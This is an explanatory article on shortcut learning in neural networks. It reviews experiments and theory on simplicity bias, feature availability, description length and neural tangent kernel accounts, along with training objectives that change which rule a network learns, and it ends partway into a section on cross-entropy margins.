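# Shortcut learning and how training objectives change which rules neural networks learn

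## Rules, shortcuts and what it means for training to reach a rule

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task using an incidental regularity in their training data, so they do well on familiar inputs but fail when that regularity doesn't hold. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier that labels cows correctly on grassland but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach, because its output depends on the grass. Shortcut learning is part of the study of generalization, which examines how a trained network behaves on inputs outside its training set.

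A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label. To train it, engineers collect examples with known labels and choose a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the labels. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a small random batch of examples for each update.

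Training produces a *rule*, a mapping that gives an output for every possible input, including those absent from training. The loss depends only on what the rule does with the training examples, so the rule's behaviour on other inputs is a by-product of fitting those examples.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a small task that makes this by-product easy to see. They drew 2,000 stars and 2,000 moons, each on its own canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A three-layer fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, reached 100% accuracy in training. When the researchers scattered the shapes over the whole canvas in 2,000 new images, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the network had learned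 a rule about position.

Shape would have fitted the training labels just as well, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The designers wanted a rule based on shape, but nothing in the 4,000 labelled images shows that preference. Shape is the *intended rule* here, the one that the designers want and that should still work when conditions change. Position is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when an incidental pattern no longer holds.

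Position and shape were equal in *predictivity*, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, but they differed in *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. Position is easy for a fully connected network to extract, because a single weighted sum of the pixels, with positive weights in the two star quarters and negative weights in the two moon quarters, already separates the training images. Recognizing a star wherever it lies takes more computation. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to favour either rule, since both are valid solutions. The researchers also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and, in this case, averaged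 their responses over the canvas before classifying. The averaging discards nearly all information about location, so the architecture ruled out the position rule even though the labels allowed it, and this network scored 100% on both sets of images.

*Default training* produced both networks. It minimizes the ordinary prediction loss by gradient descent, with nothing added to influence which rule the network learns. Networks trained this way tend to rely on the features that need the simplest decision boundary, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

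Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in four nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel. The next contains the rules that fit the training set. Some of these overfit, meaning they reproduce the training labels but fail on new images from the same source. The third class contains the rules that also pass a test on such new images, including position, pixel count and shape. The innermost class contains the intended rule, which also passes when the test images differ systematically from the training images. Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut passes the ordinary test and fails only when the images differ in this way, so it is harder to notice.

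### A pneumonia classifier that used the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same fault in medical data. They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

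The network scored 0.931 on new images pooled from both institutions. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. The large gap between the pooled score and both single-hospital scores reveals the shortcut. In the pooled test, a classifier can raise its score by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients regardless of what their lungs look like, but this doesn't help when all the images come from one hospital. A rule that used only the hospital's name scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

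To check the explanation, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only the split of cases between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because the images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the networks trained on the four unbalanced cohorts all scored lower there than the network trained on the balanced cohort.

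Later accounts have simplified the story. Geirhos and colleagues and The Gradient both mention a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and according to The Gradient, the classifier looked only at the token. Zech and colleagues found the token's influence in a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. Even there, covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia network had also learned something about pneumonia, since it scored 0.815 in Indiana. Its rule seems to have combined signs of disease with signs of where the image came from, which is probably typical outside toy tasks.

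### Expressible, optimal, reachable

Whether a network learns a given rule depends on more than whether the rule is good. We need to distinguish three properties.

A network can *express* a rule if some setting of its weights implements it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) writes the condition as

$$\exists f \in \mathcal{F} \;\; \forall x \in X: \; f(x) = \chi(x),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the network can compute and $\chi(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. This is a claim of existence, and it places no requirement on anyone being able to find $f$ from data.

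A rule is *optimal* if no other rule that the network can express scores better under the *objective*, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, including the loss or reward and any penalty terms. Several rules can tie for optimal, and the objective does not favor the intended one among them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an example in which a network assigns digits to two handwritten images and is trained only on whether their sum is correct. A network that labels every pair summing to 10 as "8 and 2" gets all of those sums right without having learned to read the digits. Since its loss is already as low as possible, gradient descent does not change it.

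A rule is *reachable* if a stated training procedure arrives at it from a stated start, within a stated budget, in a stated share of runs. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, give the idea a formal version. One small network, the teacher, produces labels, and a second network, the student, trains on them. Learnability is then the probability, over random starting weights and data, that the student's loss falls to zero:

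$$\mathbb{P}(\text{global minimum}) = \mathbb{E}_{I,X}\big[\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{L}=0 \mid I, X, T, \rho, \text{optimizer})\big].$$

Here $I$ is the start, $X$ the data, $T$ the teacher and $\rho$ the ratio of the student's hidden units to the teacher's. The researchers estimated the probability by training many students and counting those whose loss dropped below $10^{-18}$. A student with as many units as its teacher can express the teacher's rule, which is optimal because it has zero loss. But success rates differed markedly between teachers of the same size. Students succeeded most often when the teacher's units responded to very different directions in the input, and least often when the units all responded to roughly the same direction. Training the output weights faster and the hidden units' offsets more slowly raised the success rate without changing the loss function.

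Multiplication gives a starker example. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. Default training got about 1% of products right. It produced about 81% of individual digits correctly, failed on the middle ones, and stayed there even after 60 passes through the data. A twelve-layer model did no better. Yet the small network can express the right rule. To see what it was missing, write the two numbers' digits as $a_i$ and $b_j$, counted from the right, and let $r_{k-1}$ be the carry from the previous column. Then

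$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor,$$

so each digit $c_k$ of the answer depends on a running sum $\hat{c}_k$, which in turn depends on every earlier column. Bai and colleagues added a term to the loss that required parts of the network to predict $\hat{c}_k$, and accuracy rose to 99%. The rule that default training missed was better by default training's own measure.

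The cause is debatable. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to writing the digits in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. On either account, whether training could reach the rule changed even though the arithmetic stayed the same.

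The starting weights can matter as much as the objective. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset from two different starts. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy, but the one that started from random weights reached 84.8% test accuracy, while the one that started from weights trained on random labels reached only 56.0%. The second network's weights had moved only about a fifth as far from their start, in relative terms, and had stopped at the nearest rule that fitted the training data. In a two-dimensional version of the experiment, that rule had a small *margin*, meaning that training examples lay only just on the correct side of the decision boundary. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) explains that such a network stops changing because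 the gradient and its random variation between batches both vanish at zero training loss. When Liu and colleagues added cropped and flipped copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the two starts led to test accuracies of 94.7% and 94.2%.

Sometimes the gradient provides almost no guidance at the start of training. The parity task asks whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) discusses a proof that the gradient is nearly the same regardless of which bits are counted, though its authors believe that a carefully constructed initialization could still make parity learnable.

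### How to tell which rule a network has learned

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which rule the network has learned. If two rules give different answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in some distribution, their accuracies on that distribution differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For position and shape in the star-and-moon data, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so a larger test set from the same source would not help.

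What does help is a *shifted test*, a test set in which the regularity behind the shortcut is broken or reversed. The cleanest way to build one is to randomize a single feature while leaving the others tied to the label. Each candidate rule then predicts its own pattern of scores:

| Rule | Ordinary test | Position randomized | Position reversed | Size randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
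| White-pixel count | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fully connected network's 51.0% matches the position rule. The convolutional network's 100% rules out position but not shape or pixel count, because the published test randomized only position. A randomization test can rule out only the shortcuts it randomizes. Reversing a shortcut adds evidence, because a score near zero shows that the network is consistently applying the wrong rule, whereas a score near 50% might mean only that unfamiliar images disrupt it.

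The same logic applies to single inputs. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a multiplication problem at a time and measured how much each output digit's score changed. In the default-trained network, the middle digits of the answer did not depend on early input digits in the way correct multiplication requires. Researchers working with hospital data cannot reassign a patient's scanner, so they instead use outside sites and rebuilt datasets. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* uses both, testing at a second British hospital trust and a Spanish hospital and redefining which patients count as positive.

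One trained network is also too small a sample to show which rule training reaches. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On a shifted test, with pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66%. The low-scoring runs behaved as though any sentence built from the same words must follow. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that runs that behave this way and runs that don't lie in separate basins of the loss, regions that gradient descent does not easily leave.

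*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports 80 training runs of smaller language models on English question formation. For several mixes of training data, accuracy on the shifted test clustered near 0% or near 100%, depending on whether a run had learned a rule based on word order or one based on grammatical structure. The average accuracy over such runs describes hardly any of them. Some runs never settle on a rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), accuracy on the shifted test kept swinging during training while the training loss and ordinary accuracy held steady. A claim that training can reach a rule therefore has to state the training budget and the share of runs that reach it.

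### What one can change

The objective that Bai and colleagues used has a general form, prediction loss plus a weighted penalty. With the data written in explicitly, it is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, \ell\big(f_\theta(m(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, \Omega(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f_\theta$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an example and its label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $\Omega$. Default training leaves the inputs intact, counts every example equally and sets $\lambda$ to zero. Engineers who want a different rule can change four things.

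They can replace the loss $\ell$. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead, which creates an additional difficulty in reaching a rule because the network's own attempts supply the data. They can add a penalty, such as a *gradient penalty*, which penalizes certain *input gradients*. These are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, and they show what the output is locally sensitive to. They can use *input restriction*, in which $m$ removes, masks or scrambles part of the visible input so that the network cannot learn a rule based on that part. Or they can change the mix of examples, represented by the $w_i$, usually by adding *counterexamples*, which are training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

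A single moon in the top right corner is a counterexample to the position rule, so shape now fits the training data better than position does. But a network can also fit the new data by keeping the position rule and memorizing one exception.

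## Networks that ignore a second, equally good feature

The fully connected network in the star-and-moon task used position instead of shape, and the obvious explanation is that position is simpler. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on what the network learns. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each feature's simplicity could be measured this way, then checked which features the trained networks used.

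### Lines and slabs

Each input in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data is a list of numbers, 50 by default, and each number is a feature. In a *linear* feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. In a *slab* feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands along the number line. A 5-slab feature has five bands and needs four thresholds, and a 7-slab feature has seven bands and needs six. They define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

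Every feature predicts the label perfectly, but a classifier that used all of them would be more robust than one that used a single feature. Averaging the evidence from all $d$ features gives a margin that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker would have to change many features, rather than just one, to flip the classifier's answer.

To see which features a network used, Shah and colleagues randomized a group of features by swapping in values from other examples, then measured the AUC. Their AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The hospital scores are based on a different curve, but 0.5 still means guessing here when the classes are balanced.

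When the data had one linear feature and many 5-slab features, randomizing all the slabs left the AUC at 1.0, while randomizing only the linear feature dropped it to 0.5. The network's raw scores also barely changed when the slabs were randomized, so its confidence didn't depend on them either. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The result held with 249 slab features and a single linear one, in a network with 2,000 hidden units. It also held when the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the rest were 7-slabs. Networks therefore ignore a 5-slab feature when a linear one is available, but depend on it entirely when the other features are 7-slabs.

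The networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex slab features when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples. With the simple feature present, the networks ignored the slabs even when Shah and colleagues changed the optimizer, the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit), the scale of the starting weights or the amount of regularization.

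Changing the initial weights made some difference. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slab features only, then replaced an unused slab with a linear feature and continued training. The network still depended on the slabs, though less than before, and also used the linear feature. When they mixed the slab-trained weights half and half with random ones before training, the network again ended up using only the linear feature.

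The researchers repeated the test with images, each of which stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached an AUC of 1.00. Their AUC stayed there when the researchers randomized the photographs, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when they randomized the digits. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it trained on the photographs alone. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same pattern.

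*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later weakened this image result. It returns to the same stacked images and treats the top-ranked directions in the weights as the most important features. With that method, it finds networks that use the photograph. Networks thus seem to ignore the photograph because of the usual training procedure, not because of a fixed property of networks on this task.

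### A less reliable feature that still wins

When two features predict the label equally well, the training loss gives a network little reason to choose the harder one. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature less predictive. For 10% of examples, they drew its value from a narrow band around zero, where it did not predict the label, so the best rule based on it alone was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features was a 7-slab that predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained each of six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples, using 180 combinations of training settings and up to 10 million weight updates per run.

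The best networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new data. Randomizing the noisy linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. When trained without that feature on the same number of examples, the same six architectures reached about 100% accuracy using the slabs.

Training accuracy was much higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks had also fitted most of the ambiguous examples, evidently by memorizing them, since what they learned didn't carry over to new ones. The slab rule would have fitted the training data at least as well and scored five points higher on new data. The networks could represent this rule, and they learned it when the slabs were the only useful features, but they didn't learn it within the same training budget when the input also contained a worse feature.

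### The theorem

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first coordinate of each input equals the label $y$, which is +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab, meaning it is 0 for the negative class and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the positive class. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise.

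The proof assumes that the hidden weights start small and random, that the output weights stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, and that gradient descent minimizes the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, on a fresh batch of examples at each step. It also assumes that the number of examples is at least of order $d^2$ and that $d$ is large compared with $\sqrt{k}\log k$. Under these assumptions, after a bounded number of steps and with high probability, the test error is close to zero, and each unit's weight on the linear coordinate is larger than its weight on the slab by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

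The proof also shows where the gap comes from. As long as every example still has some loss, one step changes a unit's weights $w_1$ (linear) and $w_2$ (slab) by approximately

$$\Delta w_1 \approx \frac{\eta v}{2}, \qquad \Delta w_2 \approx \frac{\eta v}{4}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{\lVert \bar w\rVert}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{\lVert \bar w\rVert}\right)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $v$ is the unit's output weight, $\bar w$ holds its weights on the noise coordinates and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The linear weight moves by about the same amount every time, because its coordinate always agrees with the label. The slab weight starts near zero, which makes the two terms in the bracket almost cancel: positive examples at +1 push the weight one way and positive examples at −1 push it back. By the time the outputs approach 1, where the hinge loss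 and its gradient vanish, the slab weight has hardly moved.

This derivation depends on a slab having no average correlation with the label, not on the number of pieces. The 5-slab and 7-slab features in the experiments are symmetric in the same way, and Shah and colleagues also gave both classes equal variance on them. The label therefore can't be predicted from the class averages or the spread of these features, which probably makes them harder to learn than a count of four or six pieces suggests.

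### Ensembles, adversarial training and the reviewers' doubts

One possible remedy is to average the predictions of an ensemble of independently trained networks, which may have learned different features. This worked when all the features were equally simple, but not when one was simpler than the rest. On data made only of 5-slabs, with too few examples for any one network to do well, single networks scored about 75%, and an ensemble of ten scored roughly 20 points higher because its members had picked different slabs. When Shah and colleagues added a noisy linear feature to a set of 7-slabs, every member used the linear feature and made the same mistakes. Ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%, the ceiling for a linear feature with 50% noise.

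Adversarial training did no better. It trains the network on inputs that an attacker has altered, by up to a fixed amount, to cause errors. Shah and colleagues gave a network ten 5-slab features with small margins and ten 7-slab features with larger ones. Using all the 5-slabs protects against changes up to size 0.30, and using all twenty features protects up to 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer became robust up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs. When training used changes larger than 0.30, a network also needed the 7-slabs to succeed, and accuracy collapsed to 50%. On the stacked images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to 98% or more, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. In the supporting table, the column for randomized photographs holds values near 50%, which would imply that the networks relied on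 the photographs. The column was probably meant to be labeled randomized digits.

The NeurIPS reviewers of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) disagreed about how far its results generalize. One pointed out that it is always possible to construct a dataset on which an algorithm biased towards simplicity will fail, so the paper needed to establish that its datasets were realistic. The same reviewer objected that nobody had justified the number of linear pieces as the natural measure of simplicity, or shown how to count them in data that wasn't built for the purpose. Even the claim that MNIST is simpler than CIFAR-10 rested on intuition. This complaint about the measure is serious. Another reviewer suspected that the cross-entropy loss caused the bias, but the paper's theorem uses the hinge loss, so cross-entropy can't be a necessary condition.

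### Predictivity and availability

There are many competing measures of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several: a feature is simple if it varies slowly across the input, if a small model can learn it, if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network, or if a short program can compute it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias all relied on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequency instead.

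Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided the word "simple" and varied predictivity and availability separately. They gave each example two hidden values, a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$, both centred on one side of zero for one class and on the other side for the other class. The distance of the centres from zero sets the predictivity. They then embedded the two values in an input of 100 numbers,

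$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of unit length. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets how much larger the shortcut is in the input, and hence how available it is.

Both features carry information, so some use of the shortcut is correct, and Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They measured how closely a network's decisions matched those based on the shortcut alone, subtracted how closely they matched those based on the core feature alone, and then subtracted the same difference for the optimal classifier. A positive result means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the evidence justifies, and the maximum is 1. With a core feature of predictivity 0.9, a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias was 0.53. The bias increased with more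 layers. Purely linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

The number of pieces cannot explain this result. Each hidden value needs one threshold, and the embedding preserves that, so the two features are equally simple by Shah's definition and differ only in size. Size also matters in images. When Hermann and colleagues drew the shortcut as a circle and the core feature as a square, the classifier ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, the classifier relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background, cutting patches from it or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background did not match their type.

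### Counting bits

Availability describes what networks prefer without saying how much of it outweighs how much predictivity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put both in one unit, the bit. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of $N$ examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. They can send a model first, at a cost of $L(p)$ bits, and then send whatever corrections the model's predictions leave necessary. If $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the best model minimizes

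$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

The model is a fixed cost, and its errors cost more with every example. A complex rule therefore overtakes a simple but less accurate one at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For example, if the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per label, the switch comes at 4,000 examples.

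Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured MNIST digits, where networks had to tell low digits from high ones. Colour was the shortcut, easier to learn than shape but less reliable. Networks trained on small datasets used colour, but larger datasets led them to use shape instead, so in this case more data removed the shortcut. When colour was made less reliable, networks switched to shape with less training data, as the formula implies.

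More data can also lead a network to learn a shortcut. In a second version, the images came from several environments, and a small watermark at the edge revealed which one. A network that recognized the watermarks could predict the training labels better than shape alone allows, but the advantage would vanish in a new environment. Using the watermarks meant memorizing many arbitrary patterns, which takes many bits to encode. As the dataset grew, reliance on shape rose, peaked, and then fell as the watermarks became worth learning. An intermediate dataset size can therefore favour the intended rule most. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other where the theory has a sudden jump.

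The strength of that correlation depends partly on how one measures $L(p)$. Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the networks' excess loss on new examples before they had learned that feature. In this sense, a feature is "simple" if a network learns it from few examples. The theory is therefore a good way to predict how two features will compete from how a network learns each one separately, but it does not explain why one takes longer to learn.

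Under this account, when the linear feature and the slabs in Shah's data are all perfect, the denominator of $N^*$ is zero and no amount of data should cause a switch. With the noisy linear feature, a tenth of the labels take a full bit each to encode, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. Staying with the linear feature still compresses the data better if the slab rule takes over 4,000 bits more to learn, which is plausible for a hidden pattern in 50 rotated dimensions. If so, a large enough dataset should make the networks switch.

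They might also need longer training. Paren trained Transformers and fully connected networks on parity tasks of adjustable difficulty, for a fixed 10,000 updates. The fully connected networks improved steadily with more distinct examples. The Transformers sometimes got worse, because the larger dataset slowed optimization so much that even training accuracy stayed low. The effect shrank, but didn't disappear, when Paren increased the number of updates in proportion to the data. The compression account assumes that training finds the shortest description, which may not happen when the number of updates is limited.

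### Shortcuts as fast directions of the kernel

An account based on the *neural tangent kernel* does address why some features take longer. A gradient step on one example changes the weights, and those changes alter the outputs on other examples too. For a network $f$ with weights $\omega$, the size of that side effect between inputs $x$ and $x'$ is proportional to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\omega f(x) \cdot \nabla_\omega f(x').$$

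For example, two images that share a background may have a large $K$, so learning the label of one also changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, $K$ stays almost constant during training, which makes the whole process solvable.

The values of $K$ for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns of output over the training set that gradient descent learns independently of one another, and the corresponding functions over all possible inputs are called eigenfunctions. With squared error and outputs that start at zero, the part of the labels $Y$ along pattern $v_i$ that the network has yet to learn after time $t$ is

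$$\langle v_i, Y - f_t\rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, Y\rangle,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. A larger eigenvalue means faster learning. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network has learned only 26% of the slow pattern by the time it has learned 95% of the fast one.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the eigenfunctions for linear networks on clustered data. Most examples lie in large clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few lie in small clusters where it doesn't. The directions of the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The advantage also persists after training has finished. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to one another, the final weight on cluster $k$'s direction has size

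$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take centres at distance 1 and a variance of 0.05. A cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.90, and one with 2.5% gets 0.33. With zero variance both get a weight of 1, and the imbalance has no lasting effect.

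Lim and colleagues then measured how well different labellings align with the top eigenvectors of a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the shortcut labelling aligned better than the true one. But they had found the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's own predictions, so this is weaker evidence than if they had specified it independently.

### Where the accounts disagree

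Hermann and colleagues also use a kernel argument but reach a different conclusion about linear networks. They prove that a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature and that a ReLU network does, which fits their experiments. Their proof assumes very little spread within each class. Lim and colleagues criticize that assumption as unrealistic, and their own formula shows why it matters, since cluster size stops influencing the final weights as the variance goes to zero. Hermann and colleagues also stretch a feature, while Lim and colleagues change how many examples share it. A linear network could be unaffected by the stretching and still favor the feature that more examples share. Hermann's ReLU result depends on a quadratic approximation to the kernel, and the effect is faint, appearing only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure.

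Two simple interventions separate all four accounts:

| Account | One feature made larger in the input | More examples in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces (Shah) | No change | No change |
| Availability (Hermann) | More reliance on it in nonlinear networks | No change |
| Description length (Marty) | More reliance only if the network then learns it from fewer examples | A switch once the savings exceed the cost |
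| Kernel, linear network (Lim) | Faster learning, but a smaller final weight if clusters are tight | No change |

Hermann's amplification experiments are evidence that the number of pieces doesn't fully explain which feature a network learns. With the coloured digits, Marty and colleagues changed the dominant feature by changing the number of examples, which is evidence against any account in which only proportions matter. This result doesn't refute Lim's formula, which describes a network trained to convergence on unlimited data, but it limits where the formula applies.

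These preferences may not be universal. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019), an older kernel study, found that not every network favours simple functions. It also found that a function of a given complexity has a best depth, and that shallower and deeper networks learn it less well.

### Whether networks need the bias

If the simplicity bias comes partly from design choices, engineers might do better without it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by letting an algorithm design the activation function. An inner loop trains a network from random weights with a fixed activation function. An outer loop adjusts that function, a flexible curve with about 50 control points, to improve performance on held-out data. The researchers measured the complexity of the resulting networks by how much their output rises and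 falls along straight lines between training examples.

For ordinary image classification, learned activation functions performed almost no better than ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU produced a smooth variant that engineers already use. On other tasks, the simplicity bias hurt performance. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing sharper jumps in the output. On modular addition, where the answer wraps around like the hours on a clock, networks with a learned function converged about ten times faster. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias suits image classification because researchers chose their architectures by trial and error on images.

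They attribute the bias mainly to the architecture, but the optimizer also seems to contribute. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. On Gaussian clusters, two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient descent learned a linear rule, while those trained with Adam learned a nonlinear one closer to the optimal rule. Shah and colleagues had found no difference between the two optimizers on slab data, so Adam's advantage may depend on the complex feature being less thoroughly hidden.

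Teney and colleagues returned to images that combine an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers then learned an activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Networks with that function relied more on the photograph, even though both the digit and the photograph still predicted the label in their training images. The method requires knowing which feature the network should use and having data that isolates it. Accuracy on the photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous images, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

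## Why cross-entropy settles on the shortcut in a two-feature task

In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, networks preferred a less reliable feature, probably in large part because the reliable ones were hard to learn. But a classifier can also prefer the shortcut when each feature needs only a single threshold, the stable feature determines the label exactly, and the shortcut is wrong on one example in ten. This happens because of how cross-entropy treats examples that the classifier already gets right. Even a linear classifier shows the effect, so we can work it out by hand.

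### How cross-entropy leads to the largest margin

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a linear classifier compute a score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and answer with its sign. The *signed score* $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right. Cross-entropy and its gradient are then

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The second expression measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights. It is 0.5 at a signed score of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. For an example that the classifier gets confidently wrong, it is close to 1.

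Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that a simple network's output grows more slowly than the logarithm of the training time. With the hinge loss, an example's gradient becomes zero once its signed score reaches 1.

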